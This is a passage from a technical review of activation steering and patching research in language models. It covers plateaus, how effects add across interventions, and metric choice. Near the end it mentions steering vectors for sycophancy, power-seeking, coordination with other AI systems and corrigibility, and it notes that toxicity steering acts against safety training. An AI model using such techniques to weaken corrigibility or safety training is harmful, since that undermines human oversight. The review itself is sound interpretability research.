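Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in that comparison. The direction from activation A to another activation includes minus A, so moving along it removes part of what the model was already representing. They replaced this direction with the difference between two other activations and tested it at the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens. Real and covariance-matched random directions then had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result.

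Directions chosen uniformly at random, without matching the covariance, had a much weaker effect. Every set of sparse autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed the output more than these random directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched directions, the features had stronger or weaker effects depending on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that use fewer features per activation produced features with stronger effects.

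An additivity test on uniformly random vectors is likely to pass but reveal little about steering, because both vectors may remain on the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70 between their least and most responsive directions. At the same relative strength, one vector can be deep inside a plateau while another is past its edge.

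Giglemiani and colleagues asked whether a plausible combination of features also has a plateau around it. They built artificial activations by replacing the features of a real activation with others of similar frequency. In one version, the replacements also had similar angles to the strongest feature. Moving towards these angle-matched activations made the output jump at almost the same distance as moving towards real activations. But moving in random directions from artificial activations changed the output sooner than doing so from real ones. A steered activation is also artificial, so it may have a weaker plateau than the activation it replaced.

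### Many layers with small bends

Plateaus can coexist with accurate Jacobian predictions for single layers, because a slight nonlinearity repeated over many layers can produce a sharp one. Let x be the position on the path from activation A, at 0, to activation B, at 1. Suppose each layer changes x to

x − 0.03 · sin(2πx)

No layer moves any point by more than 0.03, and the slope at A predicts a single layer's output to within 1.5% for a change of 0.1 from A. After 20 layers, however, a point that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.02, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.98. The product of the 20 slopes at A predicts 0.009 for the point that starts at 0.6.

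With only five layers left, 0.4 becomes 0.29 and 0.6 becomes 0.71, so the curve is much gentler. Real models broadly follow this pattern. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, although a clear jump remained. In GPT-2 Large, the curve becomes sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Steering vectors are usually added in the middle layers, so their plateaus may be weaker than those in most of these experiments.

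The sharpening in GPT-2 Large comes mainly from the MLP layers. Holding their outputs at the average over the whole path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect. The version of the model without LayerNorm gave nearly identical curves. The MLP layers' Jacobians were also largest at the boundary, where more neurons switched per unit of distance. Saturated attention weights were not responsible for the plateaus in that model, though they could produce one in principle.

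In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied newer models (Llama, OLMo and Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) and also attributed the effect mainly to the MLP layers.

### Two vectors and one boundary

Two steering vectors that each stop short of a boundary can cross it together. Suppose a logit difference rises by 10 when the activation crosses a boundary at x = 0.5:

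f(x) = 10 · σ(20(x − 0.5))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Vectors u and v each push x up from zero by the same amount.

| Push from each vector | Effect of one alone | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Prediction from the starting slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 1.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 8.81 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 8.81 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 0.011 |

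At strength 0.3, each vector alone does almost nothing, but together they produce most of the possible effect, with an interaction term of +8.45. At 0.6, either vector alone crosses the boundary and the second adds little, so the combined effect is strongly subadditive. The slope and curvature at the starting point don't show where the boundary is.

At a push of 0.1, the effects add for practical purposes, because the interaction is only 0.018 logits. The interaction is still large relative to the separate effects, since the joint effect is four times their sum. With a tolerance of 10% of the first-order effect, the additive range would end at a push of 0.01. An absolute tolerance makes more sense on a plateau, and one of 0.05 logits would allow pushes of up to about 0.12. The sigmoid also exaggerates the relative error, because it omits the gentle linear slope that Giglemiani and colleagues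 measured before the jump, and that slope's contribution would be additive.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested pairs of directions in real models. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. For each they recorded the angle at which an activation near the end of the model had moved by more than a set distance. Let x and y be the distances moved along the two directions, each as a fraction of the distance that breaks the plateau alone. The points at which mixtures broke it fitted a curve of the form

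xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 1, moving half the required distance along each direction is enough. The fraction rises to 71% when p is 2 and approaches 100% as p grows without limit, so the benefit of combining the directions disappears.

For 318 pairs of steering vectors, built from concepts such as gender, wealth and programming languages, the median p was 2.30. Two such vectors therefore break the plateau together when each has gone about 74% of the distance it needs to break it alone. The two kinds of random directions, and directions of high variance in the data, gave medians close to 2. The difference held across six models, several layers and three measures of output change. It is small for steering, since the combined vectors have to go only about 5% farther than they would with p = 2.

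The exponent gives little evidence of how abrupt the crossing is. A linear response also gives p = 2 when the two output changes are orthogonal, because the distance moved is then the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Measuring the jump would require running the four-run test with a signed metric, such as a logit difference, at strengths just below each vector's own boundary.

### Boundaries along steering directions

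Finlayson and colleagues measured how fast the output of a block of layers changes as the activation rotates through a full circle. Real activations sit in basins, ranges of angles where the output changes relatively slowly. A barrier where the output changes quickly usually separates the basins of two unrelated real activations, while two artificial activations with matching statistics usually share one basin. Using barrier height to distinguish real pairs from artificial ones gave a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

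They then looked along steering directions. For a vector that shifts Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, the circle contained two basins, and the model's next token was English in one and Chinese in the other. If steering works by moving an activation across the barrier, the right strength depends on where that activation starts. They therefore chose a strength for each token that moved its activation to the slowest point of the second basin.

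On 10,000 tokens of web text, this raised the share of Chinese next tokens to 77.9%, from 74.8% with the best fixed strength, and lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%. Choosing the best strength for each token by trial gave 82.4% and 3.9%. On Wikipedia text, the kind used to tune the fixed strength, the share of Chinese tokens rose by only one percentage point. The result supports the idea that boundaries matter for steering, but a good fixed strength already achieves most of the effect.

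A threshold can also show up in whole responses. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), adding sparse autoencoder features at low strength had hardly any effect on what models wrote. Around the strength where steering began to work, responses were mostly either on topic or completely derailed. This strength differed considerably between features. Text generation can sharpen the division, because each derailed token becomes part of the input for the next.

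### Error correction or ordinary robustness

Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus with superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature creates weak false signals along others. A model that computes with such features must suppress these signals, a process the researchers call error correction. A random perturbation spreads weakly over thousands of features and resembles this noise, so the model removes it. A perturbation concentrated on a few features passes the suppression threshold at a smaller size.

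A simpler explanation doesn't rely on superposition. Slightly different prompts produce slightly different activations, and a model that predicts text well must usually respond to them similarly. It will therefore be robust around real activations, but training doesn't require it to be robust around activations that never occur. Most random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the directions the layers respond to. This explanation accounts for both the plateaus around real activations and the greater sensitivity along meaningful directions, so the GPT-2 results fit either explanation. It doesn't explain how the layers shrink a small perturbation, though the MLP results partly do.

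Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to make a sharper test with their exponent, p. Error correction for features in superposition requires the model to be more sensitive to each feature direction than to mixtures of them, even when there are more features than activation entries. This is impossible at p = 2, where the response depends on a matrix with only as many rows as the activation has entries, but possible when p is above 2. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them.

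They acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect learned robustness, or layers that move unusual activations back to the region where typical ones lie. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high exponent also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The exponent is evidence that models treat some directions specially, but it doesn't show why.

The next-layer correction that Patrawala and colleagues describe also does not explain plateaus in general. They found no such correction in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel observed plateaus.

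## Log-odds, probabilities and behaviour scores

In the same four runs of a model, two steering effects can add on one output metric but not on another. In that case, the nonlinearity comes from the scale used to measure the output, not from the model's layers.

### One pair of vectors on four metrics

The odds of an answer are its probability p divided by 1 − p, the probability of everything else. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With two possible answers, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability.

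Suppose an answer has log-odds of −3, and steering vectors u and v add 2 each and 4 together. Their effects are then exactly additive in log-odds. The table shows the same runs on three other metrics.

| Metric | No steering | u or v alone | Both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | additive |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.443 | 0.684 | superadditive |
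| Log-probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 3.47 | 2.74 | subadditive |
| Accuracy (1 if p is above 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | superadditive |

Each vector alone raises the probability by 0.222, but both together raise it by 0.684. Probability follows the same sigmoid curve as an attention weight divided between two keys, so if the answer were already likely, the same two vectors together would raise its probability by less than the sum of their separate effects.

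The slope of log-probability against log-odds is 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. Two vectors that raise the log-odds additively therefore always raise the log-probability by less than the sum of their separate effects. The shortfall is tiny when the answer is unlikely, and is only 0.01 for the same two vectors starting from log-odds of −8.

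A curved scale can also hide a real interaction. Suppose u and v each add 2 to the log-odds but together add only 2.96, because they interfere somewhere in the model. The probability then rises from 0.047 to 0.490. This gain of 0.443 equals the sum of the separate gains to three decimal places, so the pair looks additive in probability even though it is strongly subadditive in log-odds.

With more than two possible answers, the log-odds of one answer against all the others do not equal a logit difference. Suppose three tokens have equal logits, vector u raises the first token's logit by 2, and vector v raises the second's by 2. Each vector alone lowers the third token's log-odds by 1.43. Applying both lowers those log-odds by 2 rather than 2.87, the sum of the separate effects, even though every logit is additive. Only the log-odds between two named tokens avoid this effect.

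### What the advice to measure logits rests on

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends trusting the logit difference most, because most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". The guide bases this claim on the researchers' experience with the method and on an argument about the residual stream, and reports no experiment that tests additivity. The argument is that a logit difference corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore has the same effect on the logit difference whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

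The argument covers only a component's direct path to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that it fails when a component's output depends on the logit difference that earlier components have produced. They describe attention heads that do little until another head fails, and then compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose the main head contributes 10 to a logit difference. Removing it lowers the difference by only 3, because a backup head restores 7. Removing only the backup changes nothing, but removing both lowers the difference by 10. The two removals therefore interact strongly even when measured by logit difference, the metric that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

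Their advice on which scale to use is sound, because a logit difference adds no curvature of its own. But it describes how models behave only as a rule of thumb. It works better for single attention heads, where researchers have measured small first-order errors, than for patches of the whole residual stream, where the errors exceed 40%.

The logit difference can also mislead at high strengths. If the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, indiscriminate damage makes its predictions more uniform and so improves the logit difference. Two damaging vectors can then look subadditive. If each alone moves the difference from −3 to 0, and both together also move it to 0, the joint effect is 3 but the sum of the separate effects is 6. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately to catch this.

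### Log-odds that are linear in the coefficient

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use Bayes' rule to derive a linear effect of steering on log-odds. They consider the log-odds of a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, against any other behaviour. These log-odds are a starting value plus the evidence in the prompt. Steering adds a·m to the starting value, where m is the steering coefficient and a is the same for every prompt.

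The derivation needs three assumptions:

1. An activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another.
2. The log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b, and w points along the concept's vector d.
3. The probability of the answer that matches the concept equals the probability of the concept.

Adding m·d to h then changes the log-odds by m times w·d, whatever h is. This result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that the log-odds are linear in the activation. Under that assumption, every vector's effect is proportional to its strength and any two effects add, whether or not the vectors are orthogonal. The theory therefore assumes what a test of local linearity would have to show, so support for it has to come from the data.

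The full model also includes N examples in the prompt, each a question with the answer that matches the persona:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The exponent is below 1, so each additional example adds less to the log-odds. With a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering, 9 at a steering coefficient of 1, and 4 at a coefficient of 2.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas. They varied the coefficient and used up to 128 examples, then fitted the four constants to the average answer probabilities for each set. Predictions for coefficients left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. The correlation was almost the same for two other models of similar size and for Llama-3.1-70B. For traits the model already tends towards, such as openness, the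 correlation was 0.87.

The formula has no term for an interaction between steering and examples, so the good fit is evidence that a steering vector and a set of examples have roughly additive effects on log-odds. The experiments did not combine two steering vectors, so the fit is not direct evidence that their effects add. The correlation is also a lenient test because it compares probabilities. Predicting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.999 barely lowers the correlation, but the log-odds are wrong by 2.3.

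Averaging over prompts before the fit can also distort the result. Suppose one prompt has log-odds of −6 and another has log-odds of 0, and each of two vectors adds 2 to the log-odds of both. If a researcher averages the two probabilities and converts the average to log-odds, each vector appears to add 0.89, and both together appear to add 1.30 instead of 1.78, the sum of their separate effects. This subadditivity comes entirely from averaging before converting to log-odds.

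The relationship stops being linear at large coefficients. The response followed the formula between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some strength, the answer probabilities converged to 0.5 even with many examples in the prompt, so the log-odds returned to zero. The effects of two vectors that are each just inside the linear range would therefore look strongly subadditive when the vectors are combined.

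### Token probabilities that rise and then fall

A model that writes text chooses among thousands of tokens. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, adding a difference of average activations changes every logit by the corresponding difference of average logits. With coefficient a, the new probability of token z is

p(z)·exp(a·M(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

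M(z) is token z's average log-probability after prompts that express the concept, minus its average after prompts that don't. Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential function of the steering coefficient, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

The slope of a token's probability is p(z)·(M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so M̄ keeps rising. A token's probability rises until M̄ exceeds its M, then falls. Only the tokens with the highest M gain probability throughout. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M, so their probabilities peak at smaller coefficients than those of tokens inside it.

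For example, take three tokens and a vector for joy:

| Token | M | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| "glad" | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The probability of "glad" peaks at a coefficient of 1.9. Suppose two different vectors have these same values of M. Adding either one alone at a coefficient of 2 raises the probability of "glad" by 0.15. Adding both at that coefficient has the same effect as adding one at a coefficient of 4, which lowers the probability by 0.01, even though their effects on every logit add exactly.

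With only two answers, no third token can take most of the probability, and the formula reduces to log-odds that are linear in the steering coefficient, as Bigelow and colleagues describe.

The proof also assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predicted curve shapes on eleven real models, from a one-layer transformer to Qwen3-8B, with twelve concepts. For each plot, they fixed a prompt and tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most of these tokens' probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. The tokens that eventually dominated generally had the highest M only when steering was applied at the final layer. For earlier layers, the experiments therefore support the predicted shapes more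 than the formula, which leaves out every layer after the steering.

The same theory shows why a general measure of damage cannot test additivity. For a small coefficient a, the model's average error in predicting text rises by ½a² times the variance of M, with no term proportional to a. For two vectors with coefficients a and b, the combined increase is the sum of their separate increases plus ab times the covariance of their values of M. Two vectors that favour the same tokens therefore increase the error by more than the sum of their separate increases, and adding the same vector twice increases it four times as much as adding it once.

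### Predicting the effect from the output matrix

In these theories, the size of an effect depends on which logits the steering vector raises. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses this idea to predict how large the effect will be. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Billa measures the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the correct next token first. Across 24 two-answer concepts, the highest share at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

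Concepts that the lens never picks up account for part of this, because most of them also had almost no steering effect. Without them, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in the Qwen and Llama models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Billa explains the result by treating the output as roughly linear, so that the logits after steering are the lens applied to the activation plus the lens applied to the steering vector. If this were accurate, steering effects would add. But normalisation discards a vector's length, so the steering vector's term cannot depend on the steering strength. The formula can indicate which tokens a vector favours, but not how large the effect is or whether two effects add.

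The study measures effects as changes in probability, which makes its null results harder to interpret. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, steering had no measured effect on the tested facts. But a token with a probability of one in a million gains only 0.00015 when its log-odds rise by 5, so steering could have changed the logits without a noticeable change in probability.

In another case, the vector favoured the right token, "she", but raised its probability by only 0.012. Billa argues that the starting probability, about 0.4, left little room for improvement. This explanation is unconvincing because the sigmoid is close to its steepest at 0.4. A gain of 0.012 there corresponds to a rise of only about 0.05 in log-odds, so the vector's effect was small on that scale too.

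### Scores for whole answers

Most steering aims to change a whole answer, and a score for a whole answer depends on the logits less directly than a single token's probability does. Suppose each of 100 tokens independently has a 0.001 probability of being a toxic word, and one toxic word makes the answer count as toxic. About 9.5% of answers are then toxic. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds at every token raises this to 23.8%, a gain of 14 percentage points. Two such vectors together raise it from 9.5% to 52.1%, a gain of 43 points, even though their effects on each token's log-odds add exactly.

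Generated text also feeds back into the model, which can amplify the effect of steering. The examples that Bigelow and colleagues placed in the prompt raised the log-odds of a persona, and sentences the model has already written in that persona probably do the same. Suppose the log-odds that the next sentence is cheerful are 2 after a cheerful sentence and −2 after any other, so that about half the sentences in a long text are cheerful. Steering that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every sentence raises the share to 71%. Without the feedback, the same steering would raise it from 50% to 62%.

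Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured such scores on generated summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families at coefficients from −5 to 5 and scored the summaries with automatic classifiers or topic models. The table gives averages for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) on news articles.

| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
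|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topical focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A coefficient of 2 is the same as adding the vector twice at 1, so the table contains a small additivity test. For positive sentiment, one addition raises the score by 0.28 and two raise it by 0.87, well above the 0.56 expected from additivity. For negative sentiment, the changes are −0.22 and −0.47, which is close to additive. The toxicity score doesn't change until the second addition. Because the score cannot fall below zero, the initial lack of change could reflect a threshold in the model or a steady rise in log-odds from a very low start. Braun and colleagues attribute the delay to safety training, which fits either explanation.

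Text quality sets the upper end of the usable range. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap between steered and human-written summaries stayed constant for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and then fell. For toxicity, it dropped substantially above 1. Coefficients beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the summaries in all the models. Summaries first contained invented facts that suited the steered property, and at higher strengths they became repetitions of a few related words. Text quality declined less in larger models. Topical focus rose up to a coefficient of 2 but had fallen by 5, where the text had broken down. The score therefore peaked for a different reason than a token's probability does.

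Language models that act as judges also add errors. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B whether each of 32 completions for 12 prompts expressed a concept, and counted any related word as expressing it, even in a meaningless sentence. Most of the resulting curves were S-shaped, as expected if log-odds are linear, but the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. Some curves rose early, dipped and rose again. For the concept "evil" in Gemma 3 1B, the judge had accepted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad". When the researchers gave the judge examples of related concepts that should not count, most of the early rise disappeared. A four-run test on such scores would have registered this bump as an interaction, although it came from the judge's instructions.

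### Metrics for an additivity test

The logit difference between two chosen tokens is the safest metric if the text before them is identical in all four runs, because any interaction then comes from the model's layers, including the final normalisation. Researchers should compute the interaction for each prompt before averaging, and check that the text is still fluent at the strengths they test. Log-probability is an adequate substitute while the answer remains rare. Probability, accuracy and KL divergence show an interaction even when the effects on the logits add, so researchers can't attribute an interaction in one of them to the layers until they have calculated how much the scale alone would produce.

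Longer answers are harder to treat this way. One option is to compare the log-probabilities of two fixed answers, such as a refusal and a compliant reply. At the first token where they differ, the softmax normalizer cancels and leaves a difference of logits. After that token, the two answers have different contexts and so different normalizers, which don't cancel, so the full comparison is not linear in the logits.

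If only behaviour scores are available, a researcher can convert the share of answers that show the behaviour into log-odds. This removes the floor and ceiling but not the effects of averaging, feedback or a lenient judge, and it fails if no answer shows the behaviour. It also needs many samples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected 384 answers for each strength. With that many answers per run, and shares of 5%, 27%, 27% and 73% in the four runs, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.3 in log-odds. An interaction smaller than about 0.6 would be hard to tell from chance, even if all the answers were independent.

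## Experiments that combine two interventions

Testing additivity requires a run with both interventions applied. Researchers have done many such runs with patches, and some measured the interaction term directly. With steering vectors, they have usually checked only whether both intended behaviours appear in the text, so published scores rarely show how the joint effect compares with the sum of the separate effects.

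### One attention head against the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between a single attention head and the rest of GPT-2 Small on a task that requires choosing the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. They paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with a counterfactual prompt in which no name repeats, so nothing in it indicates the correct name. Their output metric was the logit difference between the two names.

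Head 9 of layer 9 copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its normal output into a counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from a normal run lowers it by only 0.294. The interaction term is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the effects of the head and the rest of the model are strongly subadditive. Head 6 of layer 8, which makes later heads ignore the repeated name, has a positive interaction because its output has little effect unless the rest of the model is in its normal state.

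For these two heads and four others, the researchers gradually moved the head's output from its normal value to its counterfactual value and measured the interaction as it moved. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The averaged-Hessian identity predicts this if the curvature is fairly constant, because only one side of the parallelogram gets longer. If the coefficients of two steering vectors rise together, both sides lengthen, so the interaction should grow quadratically. The results are averages over prompts, which may hide irregular growth on individual prompts.

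Larger changes to the prompt also produce larger interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by their effect in normal runs and again by their effect in counterfactual runs. A head's two effects differ by exactly its interaction with the rest of the model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt only swapped the two names. The correlation fell to 0.509 with prompts in which no name repeats, and it was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

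Effects add almost exactly in some artificial models. Tracr converts small hand-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to check interpretability methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores a program's variables in mutually orthogonal parts of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only where one operation uses two quantities that both change, for example to compare two counts. Orthogonal storage alone therefore doesn't guarantee additivity, and a trained model's layers can read any direction in the residual stream.

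### Removing groups of heads

The same study ablated groups of heads by replacing their outputs with the counterfactual values at every token position. Earlier work had identified 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, which gives an interaction term of about −2.5.

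Ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. Because the metric is a logit difference, the interaction comes from the model and not from a nonlinear scale.

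Interaction terms between pairs of heads can be positive or negative. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use that information to make later heads ignore it. All 36 pairs with one head from each group were subadditive, with interaction terms between −0.004 and −0.503. This is expected when heads act in sequence, because disrupting one reduces the effect of disrupting the other.

Ablating a backup head along with the heads it replaces can have a superadditive effect. Ablating head 2 of layer 10 lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after the main name-copying heads are ablated, an interaction of +0.26. Head 2 of layer 11 harms the model by 0.36 when the name-copying heads are present but helps by 0.24 when they are absent. Three other heads in the backup group are almost exactly additive with the name-copying heads, with interactions of at most 0.02. These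 heads resemble the main ones in function, so similar function is a poor guide to which components will interact.

### Patching two layers

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of layers in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on an instruction followed by a question, such as whether a given animal can fly, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied the recorded activation into the filler's position at one or two layers. If the model then gives the right kind of answer, the copied activations must carry the instruction.

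Intervening on two layers together often helped much more than intervening on either alone. On the flying question, for example, layers 3 and 7 worked well as a pair in a 1-billion-parameter model but far less well separately. The researchers report that a statistical test confirmed superadditivity, meaning a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, for every model and all eight tasks, including models without instruction training.

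Their main metric exaggerates the superadditivity. It is the reciprocal rank of the correct token, which is 1 if the token ranks first, 0.1 if tenth and 0.01 if hundredth. Suppose each patch alone lifts the token from rank 100 to rank 10, and both together lift it to rank 1. The separate gains are 0.09 each and the joint gain is 0.99, even if the effects on the token's logit add. The researchers also found superadditivity in the logit itself, which is better evidence. But they acknowledge that a raw logit can rise because a long activation raises the logits of all tokens. A logit difference would avoid this problem.

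The design also differs from adding two steering vectors. A patch replaces the activation, so a patch at layer 7 erases the effect of an earlier patch at layer 3 at that position. In the joint run, the layer 3 patch can act only through what later tokens read from that position in the layers between. The layer 7 patch also makes a different change in the joint run than it would alone, because it replaces a different activation. Adding a steering vector leaves earlier changes in place and makes the same change in every run. The experiment shows that instruction information at several layers can work together, but it does not estimate the interaction between two added vectors.

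### Two attributes with separate layers and strengths

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, report that steering vectors for different attributes compose well if each is applied at a suitable layer and strength. Previous results were mixed. According to the paper, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) largely failed when they summed several vectors into one, while Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two instructions by adding vectors at different layers.

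The experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A language vector was the difference between average activations for English and another language. A conciseness vector was the difference between activations for prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". Both were rescaled to length 1, so the strength equals the length of the added vector. Each vector was first tested alone at four layers and five strengths, and the two were then combined at their best individual settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector was added at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. In Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding layers were 10 and 22 and the strengths 40 and 60.

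Steering for language and conciseness together worked in many cases, but generally scored below a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language. Results varied considerably between languages, and were weakest in Llama-3.1-8B and strongest in Qwen2.5-14B. Steering for language and a third behavioural attribute scored above the corresponding prompt in all four models, as did steering for all three attributes together.

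These comparisons don't test additivity. The score for a pair of vectors is the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length, and relevance to the question. The score for a single vector is the harmonic mean of relevance and the one attribute it targets. Suppose the language vector alone scores 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, giving 0.90 overall, and the conciseness vector alone scores 0.6 for length and 0.9 for relevance, giving 0.72. If every component stays the same when both vectors are applied, the joint score is 0.77. This is lower than the language vector's score even though neither vector has interfered with the other, and the single-vector scores can't be summed to predict it.

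The length measure can also produce an interaction by itself, because it counts tokens and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content. Suppose an English answer has 300 tokens and a concise one has 100, for a conciseness score of 0.67. If the target language needs 1.5 times as many tokens, the language vector alone gives 450 tokens and a score of 0, since the score can't be negative. The two vectors together give 150 tokens and a score of 0.5, which is 0.17 below the sum of their separate effects. The whole gap comes from the tokenizer, since the vectors translated and shortened the text independently.

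Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overlap between the language and conciseness vectors, whose cosine similarity is close to zero at most depths but slightly positive in late layers. They conjecture that composition may require near-orthogonality. Overlap in the late layers is an unlikely cause, because they added neither vector there. When the vectors are added at different layers, their interaction depends on how the layers in between change the language vector before it reaches the conciseness vector's layer. The reported cosine similarities do not measure this, because they compare vectors extracted at the same layer.

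### Overlapping vectors at one layer

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found many more problems with simply adding vectors. They worked mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat, at the layer that Panickssery and colleagues had found best, and many of their vectors overlap strongly. For each vector, they looked for the range of coefficients over which the behaviour score rises steadily, then rescaled the vector so that this range runs from −1 to 1.

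One experiment combined an intervention meant to make the model less sycophantic with one meant to make it warmer. The results include percentage scores for all four runs (neither intervention, each alone, and both together), so the interaction can be calculated by subtracting the sum of the two separate effects from the combined effect.

| Score | No steering | Less sycophancy | More warmth | Both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
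|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | −39.5 | −33.5 | +6.0 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | −30.5 | −31.5 | −1.0 |

When Ogasawara and colleagues combine a sycophancy vector with a warmth vector, the effects on warmth are almost exactly additive. The sycophancy vector alone lowers warmth by 35 points, the warmth vector alone raises it by only 4.5, and the joint effect is close to their sum. After converting the percentages to log-odds, the interaction is only −0.02. Ogasawara and colleagues describe the result as interference because the model ends up much colder than it started. A vector that strongly affects another trait is a problem for control, but it is compatible with perfect local linearity.

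The gap in the sycophancy score is larger, at 6 points, or about 0.26 in log-odds. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had 200 questions and that the gap amounts to 12 of them.

The researchers also varied both coefficients over a grid from −2 to 2 for pairs of traits from an established set of tests. The traits include seeking power or wealth, coordinating with other AI systems, accepting correction (corrigibility) and preferring short-term rewards (myopia). The metric is the average difference between the logits of the two answers, which adds no curvature of its own. They summarised each grid by its sensitivity, the standard deviation of one trait's score as the other vector's coefficient changes. For ten pairings with strong overlap (average cosine similarity 0.756), the average sensitivity was 1.51 for plain addition.

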